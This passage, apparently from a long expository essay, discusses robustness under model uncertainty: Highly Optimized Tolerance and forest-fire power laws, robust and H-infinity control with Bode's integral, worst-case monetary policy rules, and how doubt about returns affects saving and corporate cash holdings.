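The model also predicts how often events of each size occur. In the two-region case, the larger loss is twice the smaller and a quarter as likely. With many events, the same relation gives a power law in which the fraction of events of size $l$ or more is proportional to $l^{-1/\beta}$, apart from a correction for small events.

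Doyle and Carlson compared this prediction with three sets of data. They chose $\beta$ by reasoning about each system and fitted only the scale and the total resources. For forest fires, they argued that barriers are lines and losses are areas. Doubling the density of firebreaks halves the width of each patch and quarters its area, so $\beta = 2$. For early websites, they treated a page as a one-dimensional document that its author cuts into linked files, so $\beta = 1$. Data compression is the case $\beta = 0$, where the scarce resource is the supply of short code words. The best code assigns a three-bit word to a symbol with probability 1/8. Word length grows only with the logarithm of a symbol's rarity, so there is no power law.

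| Data | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code words from compressing one file | 0 | None | Very long words are very rare |
| 130,000 web file transfers, 1994–1995 | 1 | 1 | Files 100 times as large are 1/100 as common |
| 4,284 fires on US wildlife-service land, 1986–1995 | 2 | 1/2 | Fires 100 times as large are 1/10 as common |

All three curves followed the data closely, and the fit for the fires was visibly worse with $\beta$ set to 3/2. The main rival theory, self-organized criticality, holds that systems drift, without being designed to, towards a threshold where disturbances of every size occur. Its standard forest-fire model gives an exponent of about 0.15, far from the measured 1/2. The theories also differ on the effect of geometry. In Doyle and Carlson's model, a lower dimension makes large events rarer. Californian brush fires, which burn in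 landscapes broken up by rugged terrain, are consistent with this and fit $\beta = 1$.

A good fit is still weak evidence of design. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody optimised the web of 1995 or the forests as a whole, and that the exponents look much the same in records of fires without human intervention. They suggest that any fire front that spreads until it meets a barrier, natural or not, would give $\beta = 2$. If they are right, the fit is less informative about what designers do.

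*Re-inventing Willis*, a review of power-law models, objects that Carlson and Doyle derive their power law of failure sizes only by assuming at least two other power laws. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* notes that the predicted distribution is not a perfect power law, though many measured distributions aren't either. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) adds that optimised systems may follow some other heavy-tailed distribution, depending on what their designers optimise.

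Versions of the theory have also produced different exponents. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the forest model and found an exponent of 3/2 in two dimensions, three times the figure for real fires. Manning, Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, traced the gap to the amount of protection. In $d$ dimensions, the exponent is $1 + 1/d$ when barriers are dense and $1/d$ when they are sparse. A one-dimensional model with explicit cuts produces both exponents, 2 for small events and 1 for large ones. This reconciles the models, but it also means the theory can accommodate more than one exponent.

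The claim about fragility follows from how a tuned design divides its protection, which two regions are enough to show, and doesn't depend on any of these exponents. Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential of the features they describe. Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance*, tested the claim without fitting power laws. They varied the parameters of three models of cell division to see which mechanisms were robust and which were fragile. The fragile mechanisms included targets of cancer drugs in clinical trials.

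### Paying a little to avoid the largest losses

Newman and colleagues object to yield maximisation even when the firebreaks have no gaps and the spark statistics are right. The forester who maximises average yield accepts disastrous fires far more often than intuition based on a normal distribution would suggest. Their alternative is a risk-averse forester who values losing a fraction $s$ of the forest at

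$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha} .$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this forester maximises yield. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to large losses, and when $\alpha$ is negative, losing the whole forest is infinitely bad. Newman and colleagues call the result constrained optimization with limited deviations, or COLD. Small fires still follow the power law, but large ones become much rarer. At $\alpha = -5$ the power law holds over only about 20% of the range of fire sizes.

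On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the ordinary design had a mean yield of 0.904, compared with 0.900 for the risk-averse design at $\alpha = -3$ and 0.888 at $\alpha = -5$. So the forester gives up at most 1.6 percentage points of yield and rules out the loss of the entire forest. Newman and colleagues caution that the reduction in yield could be larger in other models.

They also conjecture that the risk-averse design would cope better with gaps in firebreaks and with changes in where sparks fall, because its largest patches are smaller. The two-region case supports this conjecture. A designer who squares each loss before averaging splits the 3 units into 1.84 and 1.16. The expected loss rises only from 0.600 to 0.607, and if the probabilities turn out to be swapped, it is 0.80 instead of 0.90. This designer trusted the probabilities completely but still got some protection against their being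 wrong. An observer who saw only the firebreaks couldn't tell whether their designer disliked large fires or distrusted the fire statistics. The multiplier rule raised the same difficulty in the first section.

### An optimal controller with no guaranteed margin

Doyle had met a similar problem twenty years earlier in control engineering. The standard method of the time, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, finds the best controller for a linear system with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. If the controller can observe every variable exactly, it has a guaranteed safety margin, meaning the system stays stable even if its actuators are half or twice as strong as the model assumes. Usually the sensors measure only part of the system's state, so the full LQG controller adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the rest from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle,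 1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that the full controller has no guaranteed margins.

His proof is a counterexample, an unstable system with two state variables and one sensor. The controller assumes that a unit of control has an effect of 1, while the true effect is $m$. The system can be stable only if

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{df}, \qquad f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2 + \sqrt{4+\sigma},$$

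where $q$ is the weight on errors relative to control effort and $\sigma$ is the strength of disturbances relative to measurement noise. With $q = \sigma = 60$, both $f$ and $d$ are 10, and an actuator just over 1% stronger than the model assumes makes the system unstable. Larger values make the tolerance as small as one likes. Since $f$ and $d$ are always above 4, it never reaches 6.25%.

A designer who raises $q$ to reduce errors also shrinks the margin. The trade-off is much the same as in the forest, where the best performance under the assumed conditions leaves the least room for those assumptions to be wrong. Doyle concluded that engineers had to test the margins of each LQG design separately. He also suggested adding fictitious noise when designing the filter, which makes the filter estimate the assumed system less accurately but may make the whole controller more robust.

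In the 1980s George Zames, Doyle and other engineers developed a more systematic response, H-infinity control. A control system amplifies disturbances by different amounts at different frequencies, from slow drifts to fast vibrations. LQG control minimises an average of the squared amplification over all frequencies, while H-infinity control minimises the peak. A low peak also limits the harm from errors in the model. If the relevant peak is 2, the system stays stable under any modelling error that is less than half the modelled response at every frequency.

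Economists' robust control has the same structure. The shocks nature chooses in the multiplier game correspond to the worst disturbance. The smallest $\theta$ at which some plan still has a finite worst-case value corresponds to the lowest peak any controller can achieve. The saver's breakdown point is a discounted version of that limit.

### Bode's integral

Minimising the peak does not remove the underlying trade-off, which Hendrik Bode had found in 1945 while studying amplifiers. Let $S(i\omega)$ be the sensitivity at frequency $\omega$, the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without. A value of 1/2 means that feedback halves the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that feedback doubles it. If the controller's response fades fast enough at high frequencies,

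$$\int_0^\infty \log |S(i\omega)|\, d\omega = \pi \sum_k p_k ,$$

where the $p_k$ are the growth rates of the system's unstable motions. The right side is zero for a system that is stable on its own. Any frequency range where feedback suppresses disturbances must then have a counterpart where it amplifies them. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, relate the constraint to how much faster the system responds with feedback than without it.

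In principle a controller could spread the amplification over such a wide range of high frequencies that it would be negligible at each one, but real hardware can act only up to some frequency. Suppose the controller works over two bands of equal width, slow and fast, with a sensitivity of $S_1$ in the slow band and $S_2$ in the fast one. For a stable system, Bode's integral then requires $S_1 S_2 = 1$. If 80% of the disturbance power is in the slow band, the design that minimizes the total power reaching the output has $S_1 \approx 0.71$ and $S_2 \approx 1.41$, and it cuts that power by 20%. If 80% of the disturbance power is in the fast band instead, the same design raises the total by 70%.

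The design with the lowest peak has $S_1 = S_2 = 1$, which means no feedback. If the system is already stable, an engineer who fears disturbances at any frequency does best here by leaving it alone. In practice, engineers give more weight to the frequencies where they expect disturbances, so they again depend on a baseline model that could be wrong.

An unstable system cannot be left uncontrolled. In *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (1989) used Bode's integral to explain why engineers had struggled with the X-29, an experimental aircraft that was unstable without its flight computer. Suppose an aircraft's unstable motion grows at a rate of 6 per second and its hardware can act up to 40 radians per second. The integral must equal $6\pi \approx 18.8$, so just to keep the aircraft flying, the controller amplifies disturbances across the usable range by a factor of about $e^{18.8/40} \approx 1.6$,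 as a geometric average. If the controller also suppresses slow disturbances, amplification rises at other frequencies. The X-29's designers had to relax the usual robustness requirements.

The response to measurement errors has a similar limit. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (2016) proves a version for systems with an unstable motion, in which each range of frequencies has a weight and the weights add up to one. If the controller reduces the response to a tenth of the error over a range with a weight of one half, the response must peak at no less than 10 times the error elsewhere.

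Living cells seem to face comparable trade-offs. *Generalized Inverse Optimal Control and its Application in Biology* (2024) describes work by Chandra, Doyle and others on glycolysis, which cells use to extract energy from sugar. Glycolysis consumes some of the energy carrier it produces, and its output oscillates under some conditions. Chandra and colleagues explain the oscillations as a side effect of trade-offs between efficiency, fragility and complexity. The cell's feedback copes well with changes in supply and demand, but this requires more complicated enzymes. *Degeneracy*, a paper on robustness in biological systems, points out that new components can bring new vulnerabilities. Natural selection can still favour such components if the conditions they guard against are more frequent and more harmful than the ones they make worse.

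### Fixed defences and a mobile reserve

The previous section compared barriers with a reserve when Nature picks the hazard. The two-region case allows the same comparison for a designer whose probabilities may be wrong. Suppose the designer can spend part of the 3 units on a fire crew, which goes to whichever region the fire starts in but gives only 0.6 times as much protection per unit as a firebreak.

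| Plan | Firebreaks | Crew | Expected loss if 0.8 and 0.2 are right | Expected loss if they are swapped | Total loss if both regions burn at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firebreaks only | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Lowest expected loss | 0.83 and 0 | 2.17 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.88 |
| Lowest worst case with one fire | 0 and 0 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.22 |

A designer who trusts the probabilities already spends most of the budget on the crew, and spends the rest on firebreaks in the region that usually burns. A designer who distrusts them spends the whole budget on the crew. Distrusting the probabilities therefore shifts spending from specific defences to general reserves here, but the total budget stays at 3, so the designer accumulates nothing. The all-crew plan is the safest against a single fire, but it has the largest loss if both regions burn at once, because the crew has to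 divide.

The more predictable the fires are, the more efficient the crew must be to match firebreaks. Relying only on the crew works as well as the best firebreaks when a unit of crew is worth $1/(\sum_i \sqrt{p_i})^2$ of a unit of firebreak. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, that is 0.56. With ten equally likely regions it is 0.1, because firebreaks in nine of the ten do nothing for any given fire. If one of the ten has a probability of 91% and the others 1% each, it rises to 0.29. The case for holding reserves instead of building specific defences is therefore stronger when there are many individually unlikely hazards than when there are a few well-understood ones.

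A fire crew can also reach a region that the designer left off the list and that has no firebreaks, but it can't help against threats other than fire. Doyle and Carlson give new viruses and invasive species as examples of disturbances against which a system's existing resources do nothing. Cash helps in more of these cases than a fire crew does, provided someone sells a remedy.

Carlson and Doyle mention another general defence, planting fewer trees than would maximise yield. The extra empty sites aren't needed for the expected sparks, but some of them will stop a fire that leaks through a gap, even if the designer didn't know in advance where the gap would be.

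Doyle's recent work concerns how systems combine specialised and flexible parts. In his section of *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he writes that modern optimal control had "failed miserably on robustness", and argues that networks that must be extremely robust, from bacteria to the internet, need layered architectures. Layering imposes some constraints to remove others. A shared internet protocol, for example, restricts how every device communicates but lets engineers change devices and applications independently. In the forest, layering could mean simple firebreaks that slow every fire until a crew arrives.

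The lowest layers usually have to act on delayed information from only a few neighbours, which for decades made finding their best design a notoriously intractable problem in control theory. Doyle presents a newer method, System Level Synthesis, as the way to solve it. The method optimises the whole system's response directly and derives the controller from that, so engineers can include delays and missing communication links as constraints from the start.

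## Whether doubt weakens or strengthens the response to shocks

When economists first applied robust control to monetary policy in the late 1990s, they mostly found that a central bank that distrusts its model should respond to shocks more forcefully. Doyle's counterexample suggests the opposite. In it, an actuator slightly stronger than the model assumed made the whole system unstable, so a designer who doubts the actuator should apparently use it gently. The view that agents who distrust their models hedge also suggests a gentler response. The economist William Brainard derived the same advice for economic policy in 1967, and people have often treated it as a general rule.

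### Brainard's policymaker

Suppose inflation will be $x$ points above target unless the central bank acts. A policy move of size $r$ lowers it by $mr$, and the bank knows only that the effect $m$ has mean $k$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The bank minimises the expected square of the miss,

$$E\big[(x - mr)^2\big] = (x - kr)^2 + \sigma^2 r^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \frac{k\,x}{k^2 + \sigma^2} .$$

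With $k = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the best move is $0.8x$, so the bank offsets only 80% of the shock. Offsetting all of it would hit the target on average, but the expected loss would be $0.25x^2$ because the move's effect is uncertain. The weaker move misses the target by $0.2x$ on average, which adds $0.04x^2$ to the expected loss, but it cuts the variance term to $0.16x^2$, for a total of $0.20x^2$.

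A policy move is like a risky asset here because a larger move adds more variance and doing nothing adds none. Barlevy stresses that this asymmetry produces the result. If the bank is unsure only about other shocks that will hit inflation regardless of its policy, it still offsets $x$ in full.

Brainard's result can also fail if the effect of policy is correlated with those other shocks. If policy tends to work best when the unforeseen shocks are worst, using it hedges against them. For $x = 1$, a covariance of 0.3 between the policy's effect and these shocks raises the best response from 0.8 to 1.04.

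### When the bank knows only a range

Barlevy then takes away the bank's probabilities. It now knows only that $m$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and it minimises the worst squared miss. If $a$ is positive, the worst case is at one end of the range, where policy turns out either too weak or too strong. The bank does best when the two misses are equal:

$$x - ar = br - x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{x}{(a+b)/2} .$$

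The bank's response is the shock divided by the midpoint of the range of possible policy effects. If the bank were sure that the effect was 1, its response would be 100% of the shock. If the effect is between 0.5 and 2, the midpoint is 1.25 and the response is 80% of the shock, as in Brainard's example. If the effect is between 0.2 and 1.4, the midpoint is 0.8 and the response is 125% of the shock.

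The table compares this rule with that of a bank that minimises expected loss and considers every value in the range equally likely. Both columns give the response as a percentage of the shock.

| Range for the effect of policy | Smallest worst-case loss | Smallest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 80% | 71% |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.2 to 1.4 | 125% | 105% |
| 0.01 to 2 | 99.5% | 75% |
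| −0.01 to 2 | 0% | 75% |

The worst-case bank hedges in every row, since it makes its result depend less on which model is true. When the greater danger is that policy turns out weak, it hedges by doing more, and the expected-loss bank does more too. With the symmetric range from 0.5 to 1.5, doubt doesn't change the worst-case bank's response, but it makes the expected-loss bank more cautious. Barlevy thinks symmetric ranges may be common when economists build them from past data, because errors in the two directions are often about equally hard to detect.

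### The jump to zero

Between the last two rows, the range barely changes, but the worst-case response drops from almost 100% to zero. Once the effect might be negative, any move could make the miss larger than $x$, while doing nothing keeps it at exactly $x$. The worst-case bank therefore does nothing, like the investor in a no-trade interval who can't tell whether an asset's excess return is positive or negative.

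Barlevy criticises this behaviour because the bank gains so little from it. If the possible effects range from 0.01 to 2, responding almost fully keeps the worst loss at $0.98x^2$, compared with $x^2$ for doing nothing. If they range from −0.01 to 2, the same response would raise the worst loss to $1.02x^2$, so the bank does nothing. If the true effect is 1, the bank then loses $x^2$, when responding would have reduced the loss to almost nothing. Barlevy says the approach has a "tail-wagging-the-dog aspect", although he grants that a dire pessimist would be comfortable with it.

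The jump depends on the effect being unknown but fixed. Suppose it also varies randomly around its unknown mean, with Brainard's variance of 0.25, and that the mean is between $a$ and 2. When $a$ is below about 0.29, the worst-case bank's best response is

$$r = \frac{a\,x}{a^2 + 0.25} .$$

The response is now 38% of the shock at $a = 0.1$, 4% at $a = 0.01$ and zero at $a = 0$. The formula is Brainard's with the lowest possible mean. The bank still does nothing when the sign is in doubt, but a tiny change in its beliefs no longer causes a large change in policy.

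### Doubt about how long shocks last

Thomas Sargent was one of the first to argue, in 1999, that robustness could call for stronger policy. His concern was that errors in the central bank's model might persist from one period to the next. Barlevy illustrates this with a bank that knows exactly what its policy does but not how long shocks last. The disturbance to inflation follows

$$x_t = \rho\, x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

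and the bank must act before it sees $\varepsilon_t$, the new part. It offsets a fixed multiple $g$ of last period's disturbance. If it knew $\rho$, it would set $g = \rho$.

Now suppose it knows only that $\rho$ is between 0.3 and 0.9. In units of the variance of $\varepsilon_t$, its average loss per period is

$$1 + \frac{(\rho - g)^2}{1 - \rho^2} .$$

The denominator accounts for persistent disturbances building up and becoming larger on average. If the bank picks the midpoint, $g = 0.6$, it is wrong by 0.3 at either end of the range. This adds 0.47 to its loss if $\rho = 0.9$ but only 0.10 if $\rho = 0.3$. The bank has to raise $g$ to about 0.71 to make the two losses equal.

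A bank that minimises expected loss also chooses a value above the midpoint. It chooses 0.67 if every value of $\rho$ is equally likely, and 0.80 if $\rho$ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9, which is a more forceful response than the worst-case bank's. The extra force doesn't depend on a worst-case rule, because it arises from underestimating persistence doing more harm than overestimating it. Barlevy makes the same point in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, where both criteria produce a gradual response in Brainard's setting and a forceful one in settings like this.

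Barlevy follows Sargent in making the bank keep one value of $g$ forever. A bank that could estimate $\rho$ as it went along would have less need to guard against both ends of the range.

### Nature adds to whatever the bank leaves uncorrected

Hansen and Sargent's multiplier version tends to strengthen policy for a related reason, which a one-period case makes visible. Let a policy move lower inflation one for one, and suppose the bank dislikes large moves, so that $r$ itself adds $qr^2$ to the loss. Nature can push inflation by $sw$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the ordinary noise, at a penalty of $\theta w^2$. The bank solves

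$$\min_r \max_w \; (x - r + sw)^2 + q r^2 - \theta w^2 .$$

Nature's best push is proportional to $x - r$, the part of the shock that the bank leaves uncorrected. Substituting it gives

$$\frac{(x-r)^2}{1 - s^2/\theta} + q r^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{x}{1 + q\,(1 - s^2/\theta)} .$$

With $q = 1$, a bank that trusts its model offsets half of the shock. At $\theta = 2s^2$, Nature doubles the remainder, and the bank offsets two-thirds of the shock. The response approaches 100% as $\theta$ falls towards $s^2$, the model's breakdown point. The harm here grows with the part of the shock left uncorrected, rather than with the size of the policy move as in Brainard's example.

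The adversary in the saving models preferred persistent shocks because they did the most harm over time, and a central bank looking many periods ahead has the same reason to fear them. *Solution of macromodels with Hansen–Sargent robust policies* (Giordani and Söderlind, 2004) studies this multi-period problem in a New Keynesian model, a standard model in which prices adjust slowly and people look ahead. Economists had often found that when a central bank can commit to future actions, fear that its model is wrong makes policy more aggressive. Giordani and Söderlind find that this also holds when the bank can't commit, and that fear then also worsens its tendency to let inflation run above its target.

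### Doubt about the trade-off between goals

Central banks usually care about output as well as inflation, so we have to specify which one a "forceful" response is meant to stabilize. Giannoni (2002), in *Does Model Uncertainty Justify Caution?*, studies a bank that doesn't know the parameters linking the two. Barlevy reduces the problem to a single equation, $\pi = \lambda y + x$, where $\pi$ is inflation's distance from target, $y$ is the output gap (output's distance from its sustainable level) and $x$ is a shock. Lowering inflation by one point means lowering output by $1/\lambda$ points.

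If the bank weights both squared misses equally and knows that $\lambda = 1$, it lets half of the shock pass into inflation and gives up half a point of output for each point of shock. If $\lambda$ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5, the worst case is 0.5, where lowering inflation by one point means giving up two points of output. The bank then lets four-fifths of the shock pass into inflation, so it protects output more and fights inflation less than it did when it knew $\lambda$.

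Giannoni's own model, in *Robust Optimal Policy in a Forward-Looking Model with Parameter and Shock Uncertainty* (2006), gives the opposite priority, with the robust central bank mostly stabilizing inflation. The worst case is the steepest slope between output and inflation. This slope multiplies the supply shock as well as the output gap, so a steeper slope makes the shock bigger, whereas the shock in Barlevy's equation has a fixed size.

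Giannoni's central bank sets the interest rate but dislikes moving it. Under its best rule, the immediate response to inflation is proportional to $\kappa/\sigma$, where $\kappa$ is the slope and $\sigma$ is the change in the interest rate needed to move output by one unit. The bank considers values of both parameters within roughly two standard errors of their US estimates. In the worst case, $\kappa$ is as high as possible and $\sigma$ as low as possible, which raises the response from 0.641 to 1.424. Most of the increase comes from $\sigma$.

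This more than doubles the response, yet it makes little difference to the losses:

| Rule | Loss at the estimated parameters | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Best rule without doubt | 0.908 | 6.859 |
| Robust rule | 0.929 | 6.769 |
| Rule estimated from Federal Reserve behaviour, 1987–1997 | 1.661 | 43.568 |

All three rows assume that every supply shock comes from changes in firms' desired markups, the most harmful kind in the model. The robust rule lowers the worst-case loss by about 1% and raises the loss at the estimated parameters by about 2%. Most of the protection comes from having any well-designed rule, robust or not. Giannoni points out that the robust rule helps more when the ranges are much wider.

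Doubt can also weaken the response to inflation. If the bank knows that most supply shocks are efficient ones, such as changes in productivity, the worst-case $\sigma$ switches from its lowest value to its highest. The robust response then falls to about 0.59, below the 0.641 of a bank with no doubts. Giannoni still describes his robust policymaker as cautious, and argues that caution need not mean doing less.

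### A small model of the US economy

*Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty in a Small Model* (Onatski and Stock, 2002) compares many kinds of doubt in one model. The model has two equations, estimated from quarterly postwar US data. Output depends on its past values and the real interest rate, and inflation depends on its past values and output. The central bank follows a Taylor-type rule, which sets the interest rate at a multiple of inflation plus a multiple of the output gap. John Taylor's original multiples were 1.5 and 0.5.

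| What the central bank fears | Multiple of inflation | Multiple of the output gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary shocks | 2.71 | 1.58 |
| Bad shocks and model errors together, judged by squared misses (H-infinity) | 6.42 | 2.75 |
| The same, judged by the largest single miss | 4.80 | 3.33 |
| Errors anywhere in the model, which may change over time | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Such errors only in how interest rates affect output and output affects inflation | 3.0 | 1.73 |

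If inflation is two points above target and output is at its sustainable level, the bank with no doubts about its model raises the interest rate by 5.4 points, while the H-infinity bank raises it by 12.8. Onatski and Stock explain that the H-infinity bank responds more strongly because it guards against an especially bad situation, in which the economy is unstable on its own and policy has almost no effect on it. Only a very strong response would help in that situation, but it makes the economy volatile if the model is roughly right. Barlevy's bank with a range of 0.2 to 1.4 worried about a milder version of the same situation.

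The two most forceful rules are weaker evidence about distrust of models than they seem because, as Onatski and Stock point out, bad shocks alone could produce the worst cases behind them, even if the model were exactly right. Onatski and Stock prefer the formulation in the fourth row, where the multiple of inflation rises only from 2.71 to 3.2. Only the rule in that row keeps the economy stable under the largest model errors that any rule could withstand, so it has the smallest worst-case loss for errors of that size. For smaller errors, Onatski and Stock could compute only a set of rules that must contain the best one.

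Restricting the feared errors further can reverse the result. If the model's coefficients may be wrong but don't change over time, the rules that tolerate the largest errors respond less to inflation than the rule of a bank with no doubts. The multiple on inflation falls towards one, below which the model economy becomes unstable. Onatski and Stock also prove, for a simpler model, that doubt about how strongly output affects inflation needn't change the rule, because every rule that is best for a bank with no doubts already tolerates errors as large as any rule can.

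They also check noisy data, since a jump in measured inflation may be a measurement error that a bank might want to discount. Moderate noise lowers the H-infinity multiple only from about 6.4 to between 5.8 and 6.2. They suggest that noise hardly changes the worst models and shocks on which this rule concentrates.

### The Federal Reserve's version of robustness

Federal Reserve economists examined these questions in *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), written for the policy committee's 2025 review of its strategy. They call a strategy robust if its expected losses are small across a wide range of risks. They mention the worst-case approach only in a footnote, where they say it suits policymakers who can't or won't assign probabilities and warn that its advice can be sensitive to assumptions about the worst case.

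Even without a worst-case rule, Garga and colleagues report several reasons to depart from Brainard's advice. One applies when inflation feeds on itself, for example because people expect past inflation to continue. If the bank's estimate of this persistence is wrong by 0.3, its forecast is off by only 0.03 points when inflation is 0.1 points from target, but by 1.5 points when inflation is 5 points away. Uncertainty about persistence therefore justifies a forceful response mainly when inflation is already far from target. They also cite Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2023), who show that a weak response can itself be destabilising, because if people look far enough ahead, they anticipate it and their inflation expectations become more volatile.

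Other asymmetries favor lower interest rates. A central bank can't cut its rate much below zero, so it may be unable to respond fully to a later downturn, which makes looser policy now more attractive. A risk of recession also makes looser policy more attractive, even when the most likely forecast is good. If unemployment has an 80% chance of being 4.5% and a 20% chance of being 7%, the average forecast is 5%. In simple models with squared losses, the bank should respond to that average and can otherwise ignore the uncertainty.

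Garga and colleagues simulate a central bank that initially faces high inflation and low unemployment and thinks a recession is likely. It sets a lower interest rate than it would if it were sure that no recession was coming. The recession never arrives, but the bank learns this only gradually. Because its policy has been too loose, it later has to raise the rate above the path it would have followed without doubt. Doubt therefore weakens the bank's response to high inflation at first and strengthens it later.

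## When the reserve itself is in doubt

Accumulation protects an agent only if the reserve keeps its value in the worst-case model. The central bank in the previous section doubted whether its policy would work, and an agent can doubt its reserve in the same way. Inflation or a bank failure may destroy savings, and a company that has hoarded cash for new projects may find that the projects are bad. The consumer who saved against a pay cut didn't have this worry, because his savings earned a known return.

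### A saver who doubts the return

Suppose a saver has 100 today and will have no later income. She consumes $c$ now and saves $s$, which becomes $Rs$ in the second and last period. She doesn't discount the future, and her relative risk aversion is $\gamma$, so she maximises

$$\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma} + \min_R \frac{(Rs)^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad c + s = 100 .$$

She used to believe that $R = 1.05$ but now fears that it may be as low as 0.90. The lowest return is the worst one however much she saves, so she plans for 0.90. At the best plan, one more unit of saving brings as much utility later as it costs now:

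$$c^{-\gamma} = R\,(Rs)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{100}{1 + R^{(\gamma-1)/\gamma}} .$$

If $\gamma = 3$, doubt raises the share she saves from 49.2% to 51.8%. If $\gamma = 0.5$, it lowers the share from 51.2% to 47.4%. With logarithmic utility ($\gamma = 1$), she saves half with or without doubt.

As with the fearful investor in the section on safe assets, a lower return makes saving less rewarding but also makes the saver poorer. The second effect is stronger when $\gamma$ is above 1, because she then strongly dislikes having much less in one period than in the other. Here $\gamma$ measures her reluctance to let consumption differ between periods. Economists call it risk aversion, but nothing in the example is random once she has settled on 0.90.

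Miao (2003), in *Consumption and Saving Under Knightian Uncertainty*, proves that for maxmin savers with power utility and no later income, ambiguity about returns never lowers saving if $\gamma$ is above 1 and never raises it if $\gamma$ is below 1, and that a larger set of models strengthens the effect. When wages are in doubt instead, the saver saves more in every case Miao studies. The results differ because savings are a buffer against a bad wage, whereas with doubtful returns "the more one saves, the more one stands to lose."

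This result holds whether the doubt concerns the average return or its spread, unlike several earlier results about saving. Under any model, the benefit of saving a little more is proportional to $E[R^{1-\gamma}]$, and the same expectation determines how well off the saver is. When $\gamma$ is above 1, the model under which the saver is worst off is therefore also the one under which saving a little more is most valuable.

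The extra saving also gives little protection. With $\gamma = 3$, the trusting saver expects to consume 51.6 later but gets only 44.3 if the return turns out to be 0.90. The saver who planned for that return gets 46.6, so her extra saving makes up less than a third of the shortfall.

### Other income changes the answer

The assumption that she has nothing else to live on later matters a great deal. In the last column of the table, the $\gamma = 3$ saver has a guaranteed later income of 50.

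| Return she plans for | Saved if $\gamma = 0.5$ | Saved if $\gamma = 1$ | Saved if $\gamma = 3$ | Saved if $\gamma = 3$, with later income of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 51.2 | 50 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
| 0.90 | 47.4 | 50 | 51.8 | 25.0 |
| 0.50 | 33.3 | 50 | 61.4 | 22.7 |
| 0.10 | 9.1 | 50 | 82.3 | 0 |

Without later income, the $\gamma = 3$ saver saves more as she trusts the reserve less, because the reserve is all she will have. If she feared losing everything, the theory would no longer determine how much she should save, as happened beyond the breakdown point. With a later income of 50, she hardly changes her saving under mild doubt and stops saving altogether under severe doubt.

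The case for accumulating a doubtful reserve is strongest for someone like a pensioner living on her savings, and weak for a worker with a secure job. Miao makes a related distinction between wage earners, who mostly doubt their income, and self-employed people, who mostly doubt the return on their capital.

### When cash is the doubtful asset

Unlike the saver, who had only one place to put her money, an investor with a choice of assets can move out of the one she doubts. This usually means moving from shares to cash, as the section on safe assets describes. But cash can be the asset she doubts. Lin and Riedel (2019), in *All wealth in assets is optimal under interest rate uncertainty*, show that a long-term investor with considerable doubt about future interest rates puts all her wealth into risky assets.

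A one-period example shows how this can happen. Suppose shares have an expected return of 7% and a volatility of 20%, and the investor's risk aversion is 1.5. If he is sure that cash earns 2%, Merton's rule puts $0.05/(1.5 \times 0.04) = 83\%$ of his wealth in shares. Now suppose the interest rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. If he holds cash, his worst case is a rate of 0%, at which he would want 117% in shares. If he borrows to buy shares, his worst case is a rate of 4%, at which he would want only 50%. He therefore puts 100% in shares and neither lends nor borrows.

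This is a no-trade interval for cash. Someone who saw only his portfolio would think he was a bold investor. The result requires either a wide range of rates or fairly low risk aversion. At $\gamma = 3$, the lowest rate he feared would have to be $-5\%$ before he gave up cash entirely.

### Cash as a claim on future investments

The question matters because US companies outside finance held 1.82 trillion dollars in cash at the end of 2014, according to *Corporate financing decisions under ambiguity* (2016). One standard explanation is that firms keep cash because they can't always raise money when a good project comes along. In that case the cash is worth what the future projects are worth, and an investor who doubts the projects should also doubt the value of the cash.

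*Corporate Cash Holdings and Ambiguity Aversion* (Breuer, Rieger and Soypak, 2017) models a firm that hoards cash because it may be unable to finance later investments from outside. The returns on those investments are uncertain, and more ambiguity-averse investors value the cash less. The amount of cash the firm holds also depends on investors' attitude to this uncertainty.

Suppose the firm can either pay out a dollar to its investors or keep it. If the firm keeps the dollar and never needs it, it is worth only 95 cents to them, because of taxes and waste. There is a 50% chance that a project will arrive that no bank will fund. The project turns the dollar into 2 dollars if it succeeds and 60 cents if it fails. Investors who trust a success rate of 50% value the project at 1.30 and the dollar inside the firm at $0.5 \times 1.30 + 0.5 \times 0.95 \approx 1.13$, so they want the firm to keep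 it. Maxmin investors who fear a success rate of 30% value the project at 1.02 and the dollar inside the firm at 0.99, so they want the firm to pay it out.

If the feared success rate were 20%, the project would be worth 88 cents, so a firm that agreed with its investors would leave the money in the bank. The dollar would then be worth 95 cents, and its value would fall no further however bad the project looked, unless investors also feared that managers would go ahead anyway.

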